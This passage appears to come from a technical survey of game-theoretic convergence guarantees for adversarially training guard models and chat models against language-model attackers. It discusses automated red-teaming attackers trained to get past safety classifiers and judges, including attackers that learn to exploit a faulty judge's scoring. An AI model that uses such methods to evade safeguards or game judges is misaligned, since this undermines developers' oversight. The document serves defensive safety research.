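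The attacker's best response, as given in the first section, is to generate each text with probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(\text{loss}/\beta)$. The classifier's best response is to match the label frequencies for each text. If a text comes from an unsafe seed three times out of four, the classifier should assign it a 75% probability of being unsafe.

Deng and colleagues prove convergence by showing that two successive updates form a contraction, meaning that they shrink the distance between any two pairs of tables by at least a constant factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, every starting point therefore leads to the same pair. If every two updates halve the distance, twenty updates would bring the players about a thousand times closer to equilibrium.

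The proof needs four regularity conditions:

1. The seeds and the texts that the attacker can write are finite in number.
2. The classifier gives each label a probability of at least $\gamma$ on every text.
3. The sum that rescales the attacker's formula, $\sum p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{x})\exp(\text{loss}(\tilde{x})/\beta)$, is at least $\delta$.
4. Every text has an overall probability of at least $\alpha$ of appearing, counting all seeds together.

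It also takes all seeds to be equally common. The updates are then a contraction if

$$\frac{4}{\delta\,\beta\,\gamma^{1+1/\beta}\,\alpha}<1$$

Deng and colleagues note that a large enough $\beta$ ensures this, but they don't work out how large.

### How large the penalty has to be

The calculation isn't in the paper, but it follows from the conditions. If the attacker can write $N$ different texts, their probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most $1/N$. Therefore $\alpha\le 1/N$. The loss on a text is at most $\log(1/\gamma)$, so the sum in the third condition is at most $\gamma^{-1/\beta}$, and $\delta\gamma^{1/\beta}$ can't exceed 1. Putting both bounds into the contraction condition leaves

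$$\beta>\frac{4N}{\gamma}$$

For 1,000 texts and $\gamma=0.01$, the guarantee requires $\beta$ to exceed 400,000. The losses on two texts can differ by at most 4.6, and $\exp(4.6/400{,}000)$ is about 1.00001, so training can change the attacker's odds between any two texts by only about 0.001%. The guarantee therefore covers an attacker that keeps its variety because it stays almost identical to the reference model, which also prevents it from learning to attack.

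The number of possible texts is also far greater than 1,000, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ ten-word strings. Raising $\gamma$ doesn't make the bound useful, because with two labels $\gamma$ can't exceed 0.5, and at 0.5 the classifier answers "50% unsafe" for every text. DuoGuard's attacker trained with $\beta=0.01$, one forty-millionth of the figure for 1,000 texts.

Training may still converge at a usable $\beta$, because the contraction condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and the proof uses worst-case bounds at every step. A small example, also not from the paper, shows roughly how loose these bounds are.

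### Two ambiguous texts

The classifier in the earlier example flags requests for help opening the red cabinet but allows them for the blue one. Suppose the attacker can write only two texts, A ("How do I open the cabinet?") and B ("How does the cabinet open?"). Neither mentions the colour, so either could come from a safe or an unsafe seed. Half the seeds are unsafe. The reference model writes A for 60% of unsafe seeds and 40% of safe ones, and B otherwise.

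Let $a$ be the share of unsafe seeds for which the attacker writes A. By symmetry, it writes A for a share $1-a$ of the safe seeds. The classifier's best response is to call A unsafe with probability $a$ and B unsafe with probability $1-a$. Write $L=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ for the attacker's log-odds and $c$ for their value in the reference model, about 0.41. Putting the classifier's answers into the attacker's formula gives, for one round,

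$$L_{\text{new}}=c-\frac{L}{\beta}$$

The minus sign is there because the classifier learns to associate A with unsafe seeds, so the attacker switches towards B. The swings shrink and training converges if $\beta$ is above 1, but they grow if $\beta$ is below 1. The table shows $a$ after each round. In its last column, the classifier trains on the texts from all rounds so far instead of only the latest.

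| Round | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.5, all rounds pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55.1% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 77.1% | 60% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 11.6% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 56.9% | 98.9% | 53.4% |
| 5 | 56.6% | 0.02% | 53.4% |

With $\gamma=0.01$, the contraction condition would require $\beta$ above 800 here, although the game converges for any $\beta$ above 1. A weak penalty does prevent convergence. At $\beta=0.5$, the swings grow until the classifier reaches its floor $\gamma$. From then on, the attacker alternates between writing A for 99.99% of unsafe seeds and writing it for 0.02% of them, so each kind of seed gets practically one text per round.

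The example only works because the texts are ambiguous. Suppose instead that every text has one correct label, as DuoGuard's filter is meant to ensure. Each text's label frequencies are then 0 or 1 whatever the attacker does. After one update, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $1-\gamma$ on every text. All texts now cause the same loss, so the attacker's best response is the reference model, and the game has converged for any positive $\beta$.

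*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) reaches a matching conclusion for attacks on image classifiers. If the classifier can be any function, the best an attacker can do is make the true label as uncertain as possible. If the classifier comes from a narrower class, such as one network architecture, the attacker can gain more by also exploiting what that class cannot learn. Real guard models belong to such a narrower class. They mislabel many texts that people find clear, and DuoGuard trains on those mistakes. The DuoGuard theorem excludes them because it treats the classifier as a table with a separate entry for every text.

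### From the theorem to the algorithm

Replacing the tables with neural networks also removes the basis for the existence proof. The objective is convex and concave in the probabilities, but not in the weights that produce them, and changing a network's answer on one text also changes its answers on others. Bose and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium if the classifiers form a convex class and the attacker can be any function that keeps its changes small. They leave convergence with neural networks open.

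Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, prove a convergence result for an attack network and a defence network as the amount of data grows. They assume that training finds a nearly optimal pair, and show that the pair's worst-case loss then approaches the best possible faster than $n^{-2/(2+r)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and the constant $r$ is larger for high-dimensional data and smaller for smooth functions. With $r=8$, that rate cuts the excess loss tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in data. The result does not establish whether repeated rounds of training ever find such a pair.

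The theorem also assumes that the attacker responds perfectly, whereas DuoGuard's attacker makes one pass over its preference pairs. In the theorem, the winner of each pair is random, and the odds depend on the difference in loss, so a text with loss 2 beats a text with loss 1 about 73% of the time. The size of the loss enters the attacker's formula through these odds. In the algorithm, a text that fooled the classifier always beats one that didn't. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the attacker's probabilities for the two texts move apart, so it has no finite optimum, and the attacker's final position depends on when training stops. DuoGuard may also use pairs that have no counterpart in the objective. If the classifier got every valid variant of a seed wrong, the dispreferred text may be an invalid variant that also fooled it, which teaches the attacker to follow instructions.

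The theorem also assumes that the classifier responds to everything the current attacker writes, whereas DuoGuard's classifier trains on a growing pool. Pooling may well help. In the two-text game, pooling all rounds makes the diverging run at $\beta=0.5$ settle by the fourth round. The run settles for any positive $\beta$, because each new round makes up a smaller share of the pool, but at $\beta=0.01$ the attacker would keep oscillating for about 50 rounds, and Deng and colleagues report two rounds. Their pool also contains only the classifier's misses, so its label frequencies differ from those of the attacker's whole output.

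Double oracle, a method from game theory, is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. As *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) describes it, the method keeps a growing pool of strategies for each player. In every iteration it finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those pools, then adds each player's best response to that equilibrium. In the game with two attacks from the previous section, both attacks soon enter the pool and the method finds the even mix. In the worst case it has to add every pure strategy, which for an attacker means every possible text, though in many games it stops much earlier. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) uses this approach with populations of language models on both sides and aims for an approximate equilibrium. DuoGuard stores texts instead of strategies and never computes equilibrium weights for them, so the guarantee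 doesn't apply to it.

### A robust equilibrium that training can miss

Full best responses can be harmful when the classifier can't treat every text separately. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023). The classifier labels an example using a weighted sum of its features, and the attacker can shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature averages $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and it is non-robust if $\varepsilon \geq \mu$.

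Tone could be such a feature. Suppose unsafe requests sound slightly more urgent than safe ones, with averages of 0.01 and −0.01 on some scale, and the attacker can shift urgency by 0.02. (Balcan and colleagues use the same two numbers in a simulation.) Training then goes as follows:

1. The classifier learns that urgent requests are more likely to be unsafe.
2. The attacker makes unsafe requests calmer and safe ones more urgent. The averages become −0.01 for unsafe requests and 0.01 for safe ones.
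3. The classifier retrains on these and learns that calm requests are more likely to be unsafe.
4. The attacker starts again from the original requests and now makes the unsafe ones more urgent, so their average becomes 0.03.
5. The classifier switches back.

Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next, so these weights can converge only by shrinking to zero. If the data has enough weak features, the attacker's budget is more than twice their averages, and the classifier's regularisation is strong enough, the weights don't shrink to zero and training never converges.

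Yet the game has a good equilibrium. In it, the attacker shifts urgency by only 0.01, which makes urgency average zero in both classes. Urgency then doesn't help the classifier tell the classes apart, so the classifier gives it no weight and the attacker gains nothing from a larger shift. Every equilibrium of the game has this classifier, which ignores all non-robust features. Alternating training does not reach this equilibrium because an attacker that best-responds to any nonzero weight always uses its full budget. Bose and colleagues find that the full shift is an equilibrium strategy in a similar game with logistic regression, provided the best classifier has no zero weights. Non-robust features violate this condition because the best classifier gives them zero weight.

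In the simulation, one robust feature gave the right label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features were very informative together. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unmodified data and 0% under attack. Balcan and colleagues compared this with a method that includes a formula for the worst-case shift in the classifier's loss, so that training accounts for how the attack changes with the classifier's weights. The resulting classifier had 70% accuracy both on unmodified data and under attack. The method needs an exact formula for the worst attack, which exists for linear classifiers but not for a language model's output.

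They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With one gradient step per round, alternating training was about as robust as the other method. With two steps, its accuracy under attack was about 10 points lower, and with three it was almost 20 points lower. More steps bring the classifier closer to the best response that the DuoGuard theorem assumes, so in this experiment, training closer to that assumption gave a less robust classifier. This fits the argument for updating the classifier slowly in the theory of gradient descent-ascent.

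The two theorems are compatible because their assumptions differ. In Balcan and colleagues' game, the attacker faces no penalty for moving away from a reference, and the classifier uses one set of weights for every example. A guard model also uses one set of weights for every text, but it is far more flexible than a linear classifier, so it is hard to say how much of the flipping would still occur.

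### Guarantees that assume an equilibrium

When the defender is a chat model, the best-known theorem describes the equilibrium without showing that training reaches it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which an attacker tries to lower a reward model's score and the chat model tries to raise it. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium, the chat model's reply to every possible prompt is safe.

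The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could send only that prompt and keep the chat model's score at −1, so the equilibrium score is at most −1. The chat model could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, and the pair wasn't an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. There is also a gap between the theorem and their actual training, which uses extra rewards, for instance for keeping a harmless request harmless when rewriting it. They treat these rewards as limits on which strategies the players may use, and one limit is that the chat model must not refuse harmless requests. This rules out the blanket refusal on which the proof relies, although they state that the theorem still applies unchanged. The proof can be repaired if some permitted chat model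 scores at least 0 against the equilibrium attacker. A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones would meet this condition, but the developers have yet to find out whether training can produce one.

Self-RedTeam also uses one network as both attacker and chat model, so an update to the attacker changes the chat model too. The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that each player can change its strategy while the other player's stays fixed.

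*MAGIC* (2026) points out that when the chat model's replies are random, the theorem covers only their average score. A chat model that answered a prompt helpfully 60% of the time, scoring 1, and harmfully 40% of the time, scoring −1, would average 0.2 and satisfy the theorem. *MAGIC* treats the game as sequential, with the attacker moving first, and proves that at equilibrium every reply the chat model might give is safe. This stronger guarantee requires a stronger assumption, that the equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means the chat model's behaviour has to be optimal after every prompt, even one the attacker never sends. *DACE* (2026), which builds on the same game, describes how in real training the attacker tends to collapse to a few high-reward kinds of attack and the defender tends to forget earlier ones.

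These guarantees don't transfer to safety classifiers. A chat model can respond safely to every prompt by refusing, but a classifier that flags everything mislabels every safe text. A safety classifier's equilibrium can therefore leave many attacks successful, as in the two-attack game.

### Other recent theorems

Several newer results, like that of Deng and colleagues, rely on a penalty strong enough to make the equilibrium unique or the updates contract. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that a game between an attacker and a chat model has exactly one Nash equilibrium if both are tables of probabilities. The chat model's problem doesn't involve the attacker and splits into a separate problem for each prompt, each with a single solution. Once the chat model is fixed, the attacker's problem also has a single solution. As in the DuoGuard game with unambiguous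 labels, the conflict disappears when the defender can handle each text separately.

*DICE* (2026) gives a condition that is easier to interpret than DuoGuard's, though it studies cooperating language models rather than an attacker and a defender. The equilibrium is unique if the weakest regularisation on any agent exceeds the coupling between agents. Coupling is roughly how strongly one agent's best behaviour depends on what the others do. Under an added smoothness assumption, small penalised updates then converge at a steady rate. The threshold $\beta>1$ in the two-text game is a condition of the same kind. Nobody seems to have measured the coupling between a language-model attacker and a guard model, so a developer can't yet check whether a given penalty is strong enough.

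*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves a contraction for a driving system trained against an adversary that generates dangerous traffic. The adversary learns from preferences under a KL penalty, much like DuoGuard's attacker. The proof again covers an idealised version of the game.

The closest newer work on a classifier is *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026). It models a linear filter that detects jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from their embeddings, numerical representations of their meaning. The developer deploys the filter, collects a sample of the prompts that people have adapted to evade it, retrains the filter on them and redeploys it. The filter is at equilibrium when retraining it on the attacks it provokes would leave it unchanged. It uses the same weights for every prompt, as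 a real guard model does, and retrains on finite samples. But a fixed rule determines how prompts shift in response to the filter's weights, so the setup has no trained attacker that could get stuck or begin to repeat itself.

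## Which assumptions a language-model attacker breaks

A language-model attacker trained by reward breaks most of the assumptions that the convergence theorems make about the two players. Some of these violations remove the convergence guarantee, while others only slow convergence.

### Training data that react to the classifier

Ordinary supervised learning assumes stationarity, meaning that examples keep coming from the same distribution whatever the classifier does. In adversarial training the attacker changes its texts in response to the classifier. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of feedback in general. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that a model with parameters $\theta$ brings about, and analyse a developer who keeps retraining on the data that the last model produced:

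$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\text{loss}(z;\theta)\right]$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model.

Their theorem involves three constants. The loss must curve upward in $\theta$ by at least $\mu$, and its gradient may change by at most $\ell$ times any change in $\theta$ or in the data. The sensitivity $s$ limits the reaction: when the parameters move by some distance, the data may move by at most $s$ times as much. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

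$$s<\frac{\mu}{\ell}$$

If the model moves by 1, the data move by at most $s$, which changes the gradient by at most $s\ell$. Since the loss has curvature $\mu$, its minimum moves by at most $s\ell/\mu$. If that ratio is below 1, each round of retraining moves the model less than the last.

Take a detector with one parameter $\theta$, its estimate of how formal attacks are on some scale. Its loss on an attack of formality $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, so $\mu=\ell=1$. Attackers write at formality $1-s\theta$, which means that the more formal the detector expects attacks to be, the less formal they get. Retraining sets $\theta$ to whatever formality the detector has just seen:

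$$\theta_{\text{new}}=1-s\theta$$

With $s=0.5$ and a starting estimate of 0, the next estimates are 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, which approach two thirds. With $s=1$ they alternate between 1 and 0 forever. With $s=1.5$ they are 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, with swings that keep growing. The game with two ambiguous texts followed the same rule, with $1/\beta$ in place of $s$. A KL penalty therefore helps by making the attacker less sensitive to the classifier.

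The condition is hard to meet. If $\ell/\mu$ is 100, the data may move only a hundredth as far as the classifier. If the loss has no curvature, as in the two-attack game, Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can jump between extremes at any positive sensitivity.

Smaller steps can help the detector settle. If it moves only halfway towards the new value each round, the run with $s=1.5$ goes 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and settles at 0.4. This works because the attackers move away from the detector. If they moved towards it, writing at formality $1+1.5\theta$, every step would take the detector further from the stable point. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that once $s$ reaches $\mu/\ell$, there are problems on which gradient descent fails for any choice of step sizes.

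Training on older data can also help convergence. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) average the data from the last two rounds. Under a related set of assumptions, this raises the threshold for convergence from 1 to about 1.155. Averaging helps the detector more, making it converge for any $s$ below 2.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the threshold. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just above the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data react linearly, as in the detector example but with many parameters. More regularisation would increase $\mu$ and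 restore the condition, but they warn that it can destroy the equilibria worth finding.

A stable classifier isn't necessarily a good one. It is the best response to the attacks it currently provokes, but a developer wants the classifier that does best after the attacker has adapted to it. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two classifiers are close together when sensitivity is low and curvature is high. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), without such conditions an algorithm can settle on a stable point that has the highest possible loss after adaptation.

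### Neural networks and attackers with a memory

A guard model's loss isn't convex in its weights. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) treat the loss as a function of the model's predictions instead. Squared error, for instance, is convex in the predicted probability. They prove that retraining converges to a stable classifier, or at least gets close to one, if the data change little enough when the predictions change.

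The price is a stricter measure of how far the data have moved, the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2(P',P)=\sum_z\frac{\left(P'(z)-P(z)\right)^2}{P(z)}$$

which may be at most $s$ times the mean squared change in the predictions. Suppose the attacker writes some attack once in a million tries, and after a change in the classifier writes it once in ten. That attack alone contributes about 10,000 to the sum. The mean squared change in predicted probabilities can't exceed 1, so $s$ has to be at least 10,000, while for squared error the theorem needs $s$ below 1. Training by reward is supposed to make rare attacks common, so it is hard to see how a useful attacker could meet this condition. The example that Mofakhami and colleagues give is much milder. People whose social media posts a filter rejects change a few features and try again, and the new features come from the same distribution as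 before.

*Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) does not assume that the loss is convex. It models a developer who takes gradient steps on fresh data, as an email provider might do with a spam filter. It guarantees only a classifier whose loss has a small gradient on the data that arises after the classifier is released. The remaining error grows with the attacker's sensitivity and with the noise in the gradients, and shrinks if the developer takes more steps between releases. *SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, 2025) removes the part of this error due to noise. Neither result helps much when the attacker is very sensitive, because the error is then large.

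Perdomo and colleagues assume that releasing the same model at two different times produces the same data. A trained attacker keeps its weights from one round to the next, so the same classifier could face different attacks in round 3 and round 9. Tava's attacker, for example, kept changing which kind of attack it used most, even though the defender never changed.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) contains the result that best fits this situation. It requires no assumption about how the data change in response to the classifier, and it extends to data that depend on the whole history of released models. It does require no-regret learning, meaning that the classifier's average loss over the run approaches that of the best single classifier in hindsight. If the developer then picks one of the run's classifiers at random for each decision,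 the mixture is stable. Retraining on all the data so far is one way to learn without regret, and it is close to what DuoGuard does with its growing pool.

Known methods guarantee low regret for convex losses, but not when training the weights of a neural network. Stability here means only that no other single classifier would have done better on the attacks this run produced, and all of them might have done badly.

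### A reward that changes with the defender

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action keeps the same expected reward. The attacker breaks this assumption because its environment includes the defender, and each defender update changes which attacks are rewarded.

Freezing the defender while the attacker trains, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, restores a fixed environment within each block of steps, but updating the defender between blocks makes the attacker's stored samples outdated. Suppose a preference pair ranks the story about the red cabinet above the plain request because the story got past the classifier. If the classifier has since learned to flag such stories, neither text works any more, but training on the pair still pushes the attacker toward writing stories. GRPO corrects for samples from a slightly older attacker by comparing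 the old and new probabilities of each token, but it has no such correction for rewards from an older defender.

The classifier doesn't have this difficulty, because a text's true label doesn't depend on which classifier processes it. Shang and colleagues can therefore reuse saved examples, including some from before the first round, without rerunning the tool calls.

The size of the change varies. In the cross-play test in *FORK*, the third of four attackers was the strongest against the first three guardrails, the second attacker was the strongest against the fourth guardrail, and the fourth attacker was the strongest against the last. The best attacker therefore depended on the guardrail, but the test used only 65 pairs, all from the training set, so the ranking could easily be partly chance. In Tava's follow-up study, by contrast, attacks that resembled recent successes kept almost the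 same advantage whether or not the defender had just been updated. Each defender update in that study was small, so the reward probably changed little from one round to the next.

A little staleness may even help. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* introduces AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a chat model at the same time. Both generate their training text using running averages of their weights, which lag behind the current weights. When the researchers used the current weights instead, the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from the HarmBench benchmark rose from 4.7% to 19.9%. They suggest that averaging smooths out overreactions to recent changes. But the averages lag only slightly, so the comparison doesn't test rewards that are several rounds old.

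### Sampled gradients and sudden thresholds

Text is discrete, but the attacker's expected success rate is still a smooth function of its weights, because the probability of each word varies smoothly with them. However, training has to estimate the gradient from samples. The theorems of Lin and colleagues allow for noisy gradients if the estimates are right on average and their variance is limited, but training then needs many more estimates.

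The estimates are very noisy when successes are rare. If one attack in a hundred works, 85% of groups of 16 contain no success and give the attacker no training signal. In the first updates of Tava's runs, about 4.2% of attacks succeeded. If every request had been equally hard, about half the groups would have contained a success. The actual share of groups with a signal started at 39%, presumably because some requests were much harder than others.

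GRPO's estimates are also not right on average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to requests on which almost all attacks fail, or almost all succeed. For a request whose attacks succeed with probability $p$, a large group gives the expected update

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

instead of $\nabla p$. In groups of 16, an improvement on a request with a 1% success rate counts about twice as much as the same improvement on a request with a 50% success rate. The attacker therefore climbs a different function from the one that the classifier descends. For a single request both functions have the same maximum, but an attacker with one set of weights for all requests has to make trade-offs between them, and the rescaling changes those trade-offs.

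The objective can also jump when the classifier changes slightly. If the attacker earns 1 for any text that the classifier scores below 50% unsafe, then moving a text's score from 49.9% to 50.1% cuts the reward from 1 to 0. Such a jump can keep retraining from converging. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the data become 0 if the number is at least a half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. A graded reward, such as the committee confidence that Pahwa and colleagues use, avoids the jump.

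### The step-size ratio in practice

Borkar (1997) proved the classic result on two-timescale stochastic approximation, in which one quantity is updated quickly and another slowly from noisy data. Both step sizes must shrink, slowly enough that the quantities can still move any distance but fast enough for the noise to average out. The slow quantity's step must also become negligible relative to the fast one's. Steps of $1/n$ for the classifier and $1/n^{0.6}$ for the attacker meet these conditions. The attacker's step is then about 16 times the classifier's after a thousand steps and 250 times after a million.

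In actual runs, Tava's attacker has a learning rate of 0.0002 and the chat-model defender has one of 0.00002, a nominal ratio of 10 that never grows. The attacker's rate is constant except for a four-step warm-up at the start of each update. But the attacker takes up to 128 optimizer steps per round and the defender about 12, so the ratio can exceed 100 when each learning rate is multiplied by its number of steps.

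Even that ratio doesn't measure how far the players actually move, because the attacker's optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 therefore moves as far as one whose gradient is always 1. Plain gradient descent slows down near an equilibrium because the gradients get smaller, but AdamW scales up the remaining gradient, including the noise, so a player with a constant learning rate keeps moving.

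Tava also restarts the optimizer for every attacker update. On the first step after a restart, the optimizer estimates both the average gradient and the typical gradient size from the same single sample, so every weight moves up or down by the full current learning rate. Clipping a large gradient has no effect on that step because it shrinks both estimates equally. The warm-up is meant to soften these early steps. GRPO's own clipping doesn't firmly limit the update either. Once a token's probability has moved by 20% in the rewarded direction, the reward stops pushing it further, but nothing pulls it back. Even with identical settings, the first update moved the attacker by a KL divergence of 2.23 in one Tava run and 192 in another.

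AdvGame updates both models at every step, and the paper lists a single learning rate of 0.000001, which suggests a nominal ratio of 1 between their update rates. A developer applying the theory would do better to measure how far each model's outputs move in a round.

### Concave in the probabilities but not in the weights

The theorems of Lin and colleagues assume that the objective is concave in the variables the attacker's training adjusts. Training a language-model attacker adjusts its weights, and the objective is not concave in those, although it is concave in the probabilities the model assigns to attacks.

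An attacker with a single weight $w$ is enough to show the difference. With probability $\sigma(w)=1/(1+e^{-w})$ it writes an attack that always works, and otherwise it writes one that never works. Its success rate is therefore $\sigma(w)$, which isn't concave because it curves upward when $w<0$. The weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition can hold only with a constant $\mu$ too small to be useful. At $w=-5$, the attacker writes the working attack 0.7% of the time, and the slope is only 0.0066 even though nearly all of the possible improvement is still ahead. So $\mu$ can be at most 0.000022, which makes the condition number $\kappa$ at least 4,300. Ha's theorem calls for a step-size ratio of order $\kappa^2$, which would be about 19 million. If the working attack is even rarer at the start, the ratio is even larger.

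The same thing happens after the attacker has narrowed to one kind of attack. Suppose it writes that attack 99.3% of the time, and the classifier learns to block it while the other attack starts to work. The slope towards the other attack is again 0.0066, and only about one in ten groups of 16 attacks contains an example of it. Loss of diversity and failure to converge are connected here because the narrowed attacker is slow to switch, so it can stop being the fast player that the theorems assume, whatever its learning rate.

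### Payoffs that don't sum to zero

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Most real training loops add rewards and penalties that break this rule, but many of these leave the game equivalent to a zero-sum one. Suppose the classifier is penalized for flagging text from a fixed collection of benign examples. The attacker can't influence that penalty, so adding the same amount to the attacker's payoff would make the game zero-sum again without changing the attacker's incentives. The same argument applies to a KL penalty on the attacker, and to a validity check if the classifier also ignores invalid texts. The non-zero-sum reward that Pahwa and colleagues describe therefore departs less from the theory than it seems to.

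Some changes can't be repaired this way. AdvGame argues that reversing the chat model's reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by getting the model to produce gibberish, which neither helps the user nor declines well. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker when the chat model complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. Gibberish is then bad for both players, so the game is no longer zero-sum and minimax theorems don't apply.

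Errors by the judge are harder to notice. Suppose 2% of attacks truly succeed and the judge wrongly counts 3% of the failures as successes. Of every 1,000 attacks, the attacker is rewarded for 20 real successes and about 29 failures. At that stage, it mostly learns to fool the judge. If the defender's reward is one minus the same judge's score, as in the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues, that part of the game is still zero-sum. Training may even converge, but to an equilibrium of the game as the judge scores it, which may differ from the game the developer cares about.

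AdvGame provides some evidence that this matters. In the standard version, a judge chooses the better of two replies. When the judge instead scored each reply separately, the reward curves looked better for both players, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. The researchers suspect that the models learned to exploit the scoring. Noisier scores could also have weakened the defender, though they wouldn't obviously explain the better reward curves.

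The attacker can also change the meaning of the request it rewrites. When Liu and colleagues trained their attacker against a fixed chat model, the share of rewritten requests that kept the original meaning fell to about 60%. A judge that checks only whether the reply is harmful might not detect this. For a safety classifier, the change is label drift, the mismatch between text and label that DuoGuard's filter is meant to catch. AdvGame uses a separate check for faithfulness and never ranks an unfaithful rewrite above a faithful one, but this check is as fallible as DuoGuard's filter.

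### A few dozen rounds at most

Many theorems describe what happens after a large number of small updates, but training runs can be short. Deng and colleagues report two rounds, *FORK* reports four on each side, Shang and colleagues report ten, and Tava reports twelve. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe rewards that level off after about 500 steps in blocks of ten, which makes 25 rounds.

The number of retraining rounds needed depends on how fast the players approach equilibrium. If each round halves the distance, seven rounds reduce it a hundredfold. If each round cuts it by 10%, the same reduction takes 44 rounds, and at 1% it takes 459. Twelve rounds are enough for that reduction only if each one removes about a third of the distance. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that the convergence rate in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem is the best possible for ordinary retraining, so a developer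 can't count on converging faster than the formula in the worst cases.

The rounds are also small. Shang and colleagues aim for 320 training records per round and keep 130 to 170 after filtering. The finite-sample version of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem assumes a number of examples per round that grows exponentially with the number of features. That number is on the order of ten billion for ten features when the product of sensitivity and target precision is 0.1, and the embedding of a single prompt usually has hundreds of features. The bound is surely pessimistic, but it does not support using rounds of 150 records.

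### Which failures void a theorem

| Failure | Effect on the theorems |
|---|---|
| The attacker reacts strongly to small changes in the classifier | Voids convergence of full retraining, though smaller steps or pooled data sometimes restore it |
| The attacker's weights carry over between rounds | Voids results that assume a fixed reaction, but not the result of Farina and Perdomo, which needs low regret |
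| The attacker's reward changes with every defender update | Slows convergence if the defender changes slowly enough for the attacker to keep up, and otherwise voids the guarantee |
| Gradients come from samples | Slows convergence |
| GRPO rescales rewards within each group | Voids theorems about a single shared objective |
| AdamW runs at a constant learning rate | Voids convergence to a point, so the players can at best stay near one |
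| The objective isn't concave in the attacker's weights | Voids the guarantees from any starting point, though local ones may still apply |
| The judge makes mistakes | Leaves the theorem valid for the wrong game |
| Training stops after a few rounds | Leaves the theorem valid, but the run may end far from equilibrium |

A developer can fix some of these problems easily. Learning rates can decay, and GRPO works without dividing by the standard deviation. Making the judge more accurate is harder but possible. Nobody has a comparable fix for the missing concavity, so even a carefully designed loop does not guarantee that the attacker will find the classifier's worst weaknesses.

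## Experiments that train a guard model in rounds

Researchers were training classifiers against attacks in rounds before language models could write the attacks well. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They ran three rounds of attacks and, after each one, trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. In the first round, contractors wrote attacks by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The team also tried, unsuccessfully, to fine-tune a language model to generate attacks.

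The researchers measured progress by how long a contractor needed to find a new mistake. With the tool, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes, and without it from 20 to 44. An ordinary test set would have shown almost no change, because every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries in randomly sampled continuations, at a threshold strict enough to reject about a quarter of the harmless continuations. However, the doubled times partly reflect the contractors' habits. They tended to submit borderline cases, while the researchers, who searched in other ways, still found blatant failures.

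The experiments from 2025 and 2026 automate the attacker. This makes rounds easier to run, but makes it harder to tell whether a guard improves because the attacker adapts or because each round adds training data.

### How much the attacker contributes

DuoGuard starts from about two million labelled texts, 81% of them in English. Its classifier has 0.5 billion parameters, and the attacker is an uncensored 8-billion-parameter model. Deng and colleagues score the classifier by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of unsafe texts it flags, on a scale from 0 to 100. The classifier averages 74.9 on six English benchmarks. LlamaGuard3, a guard model 16 times as large, averages 63.4, although it scores higher on two of the six.

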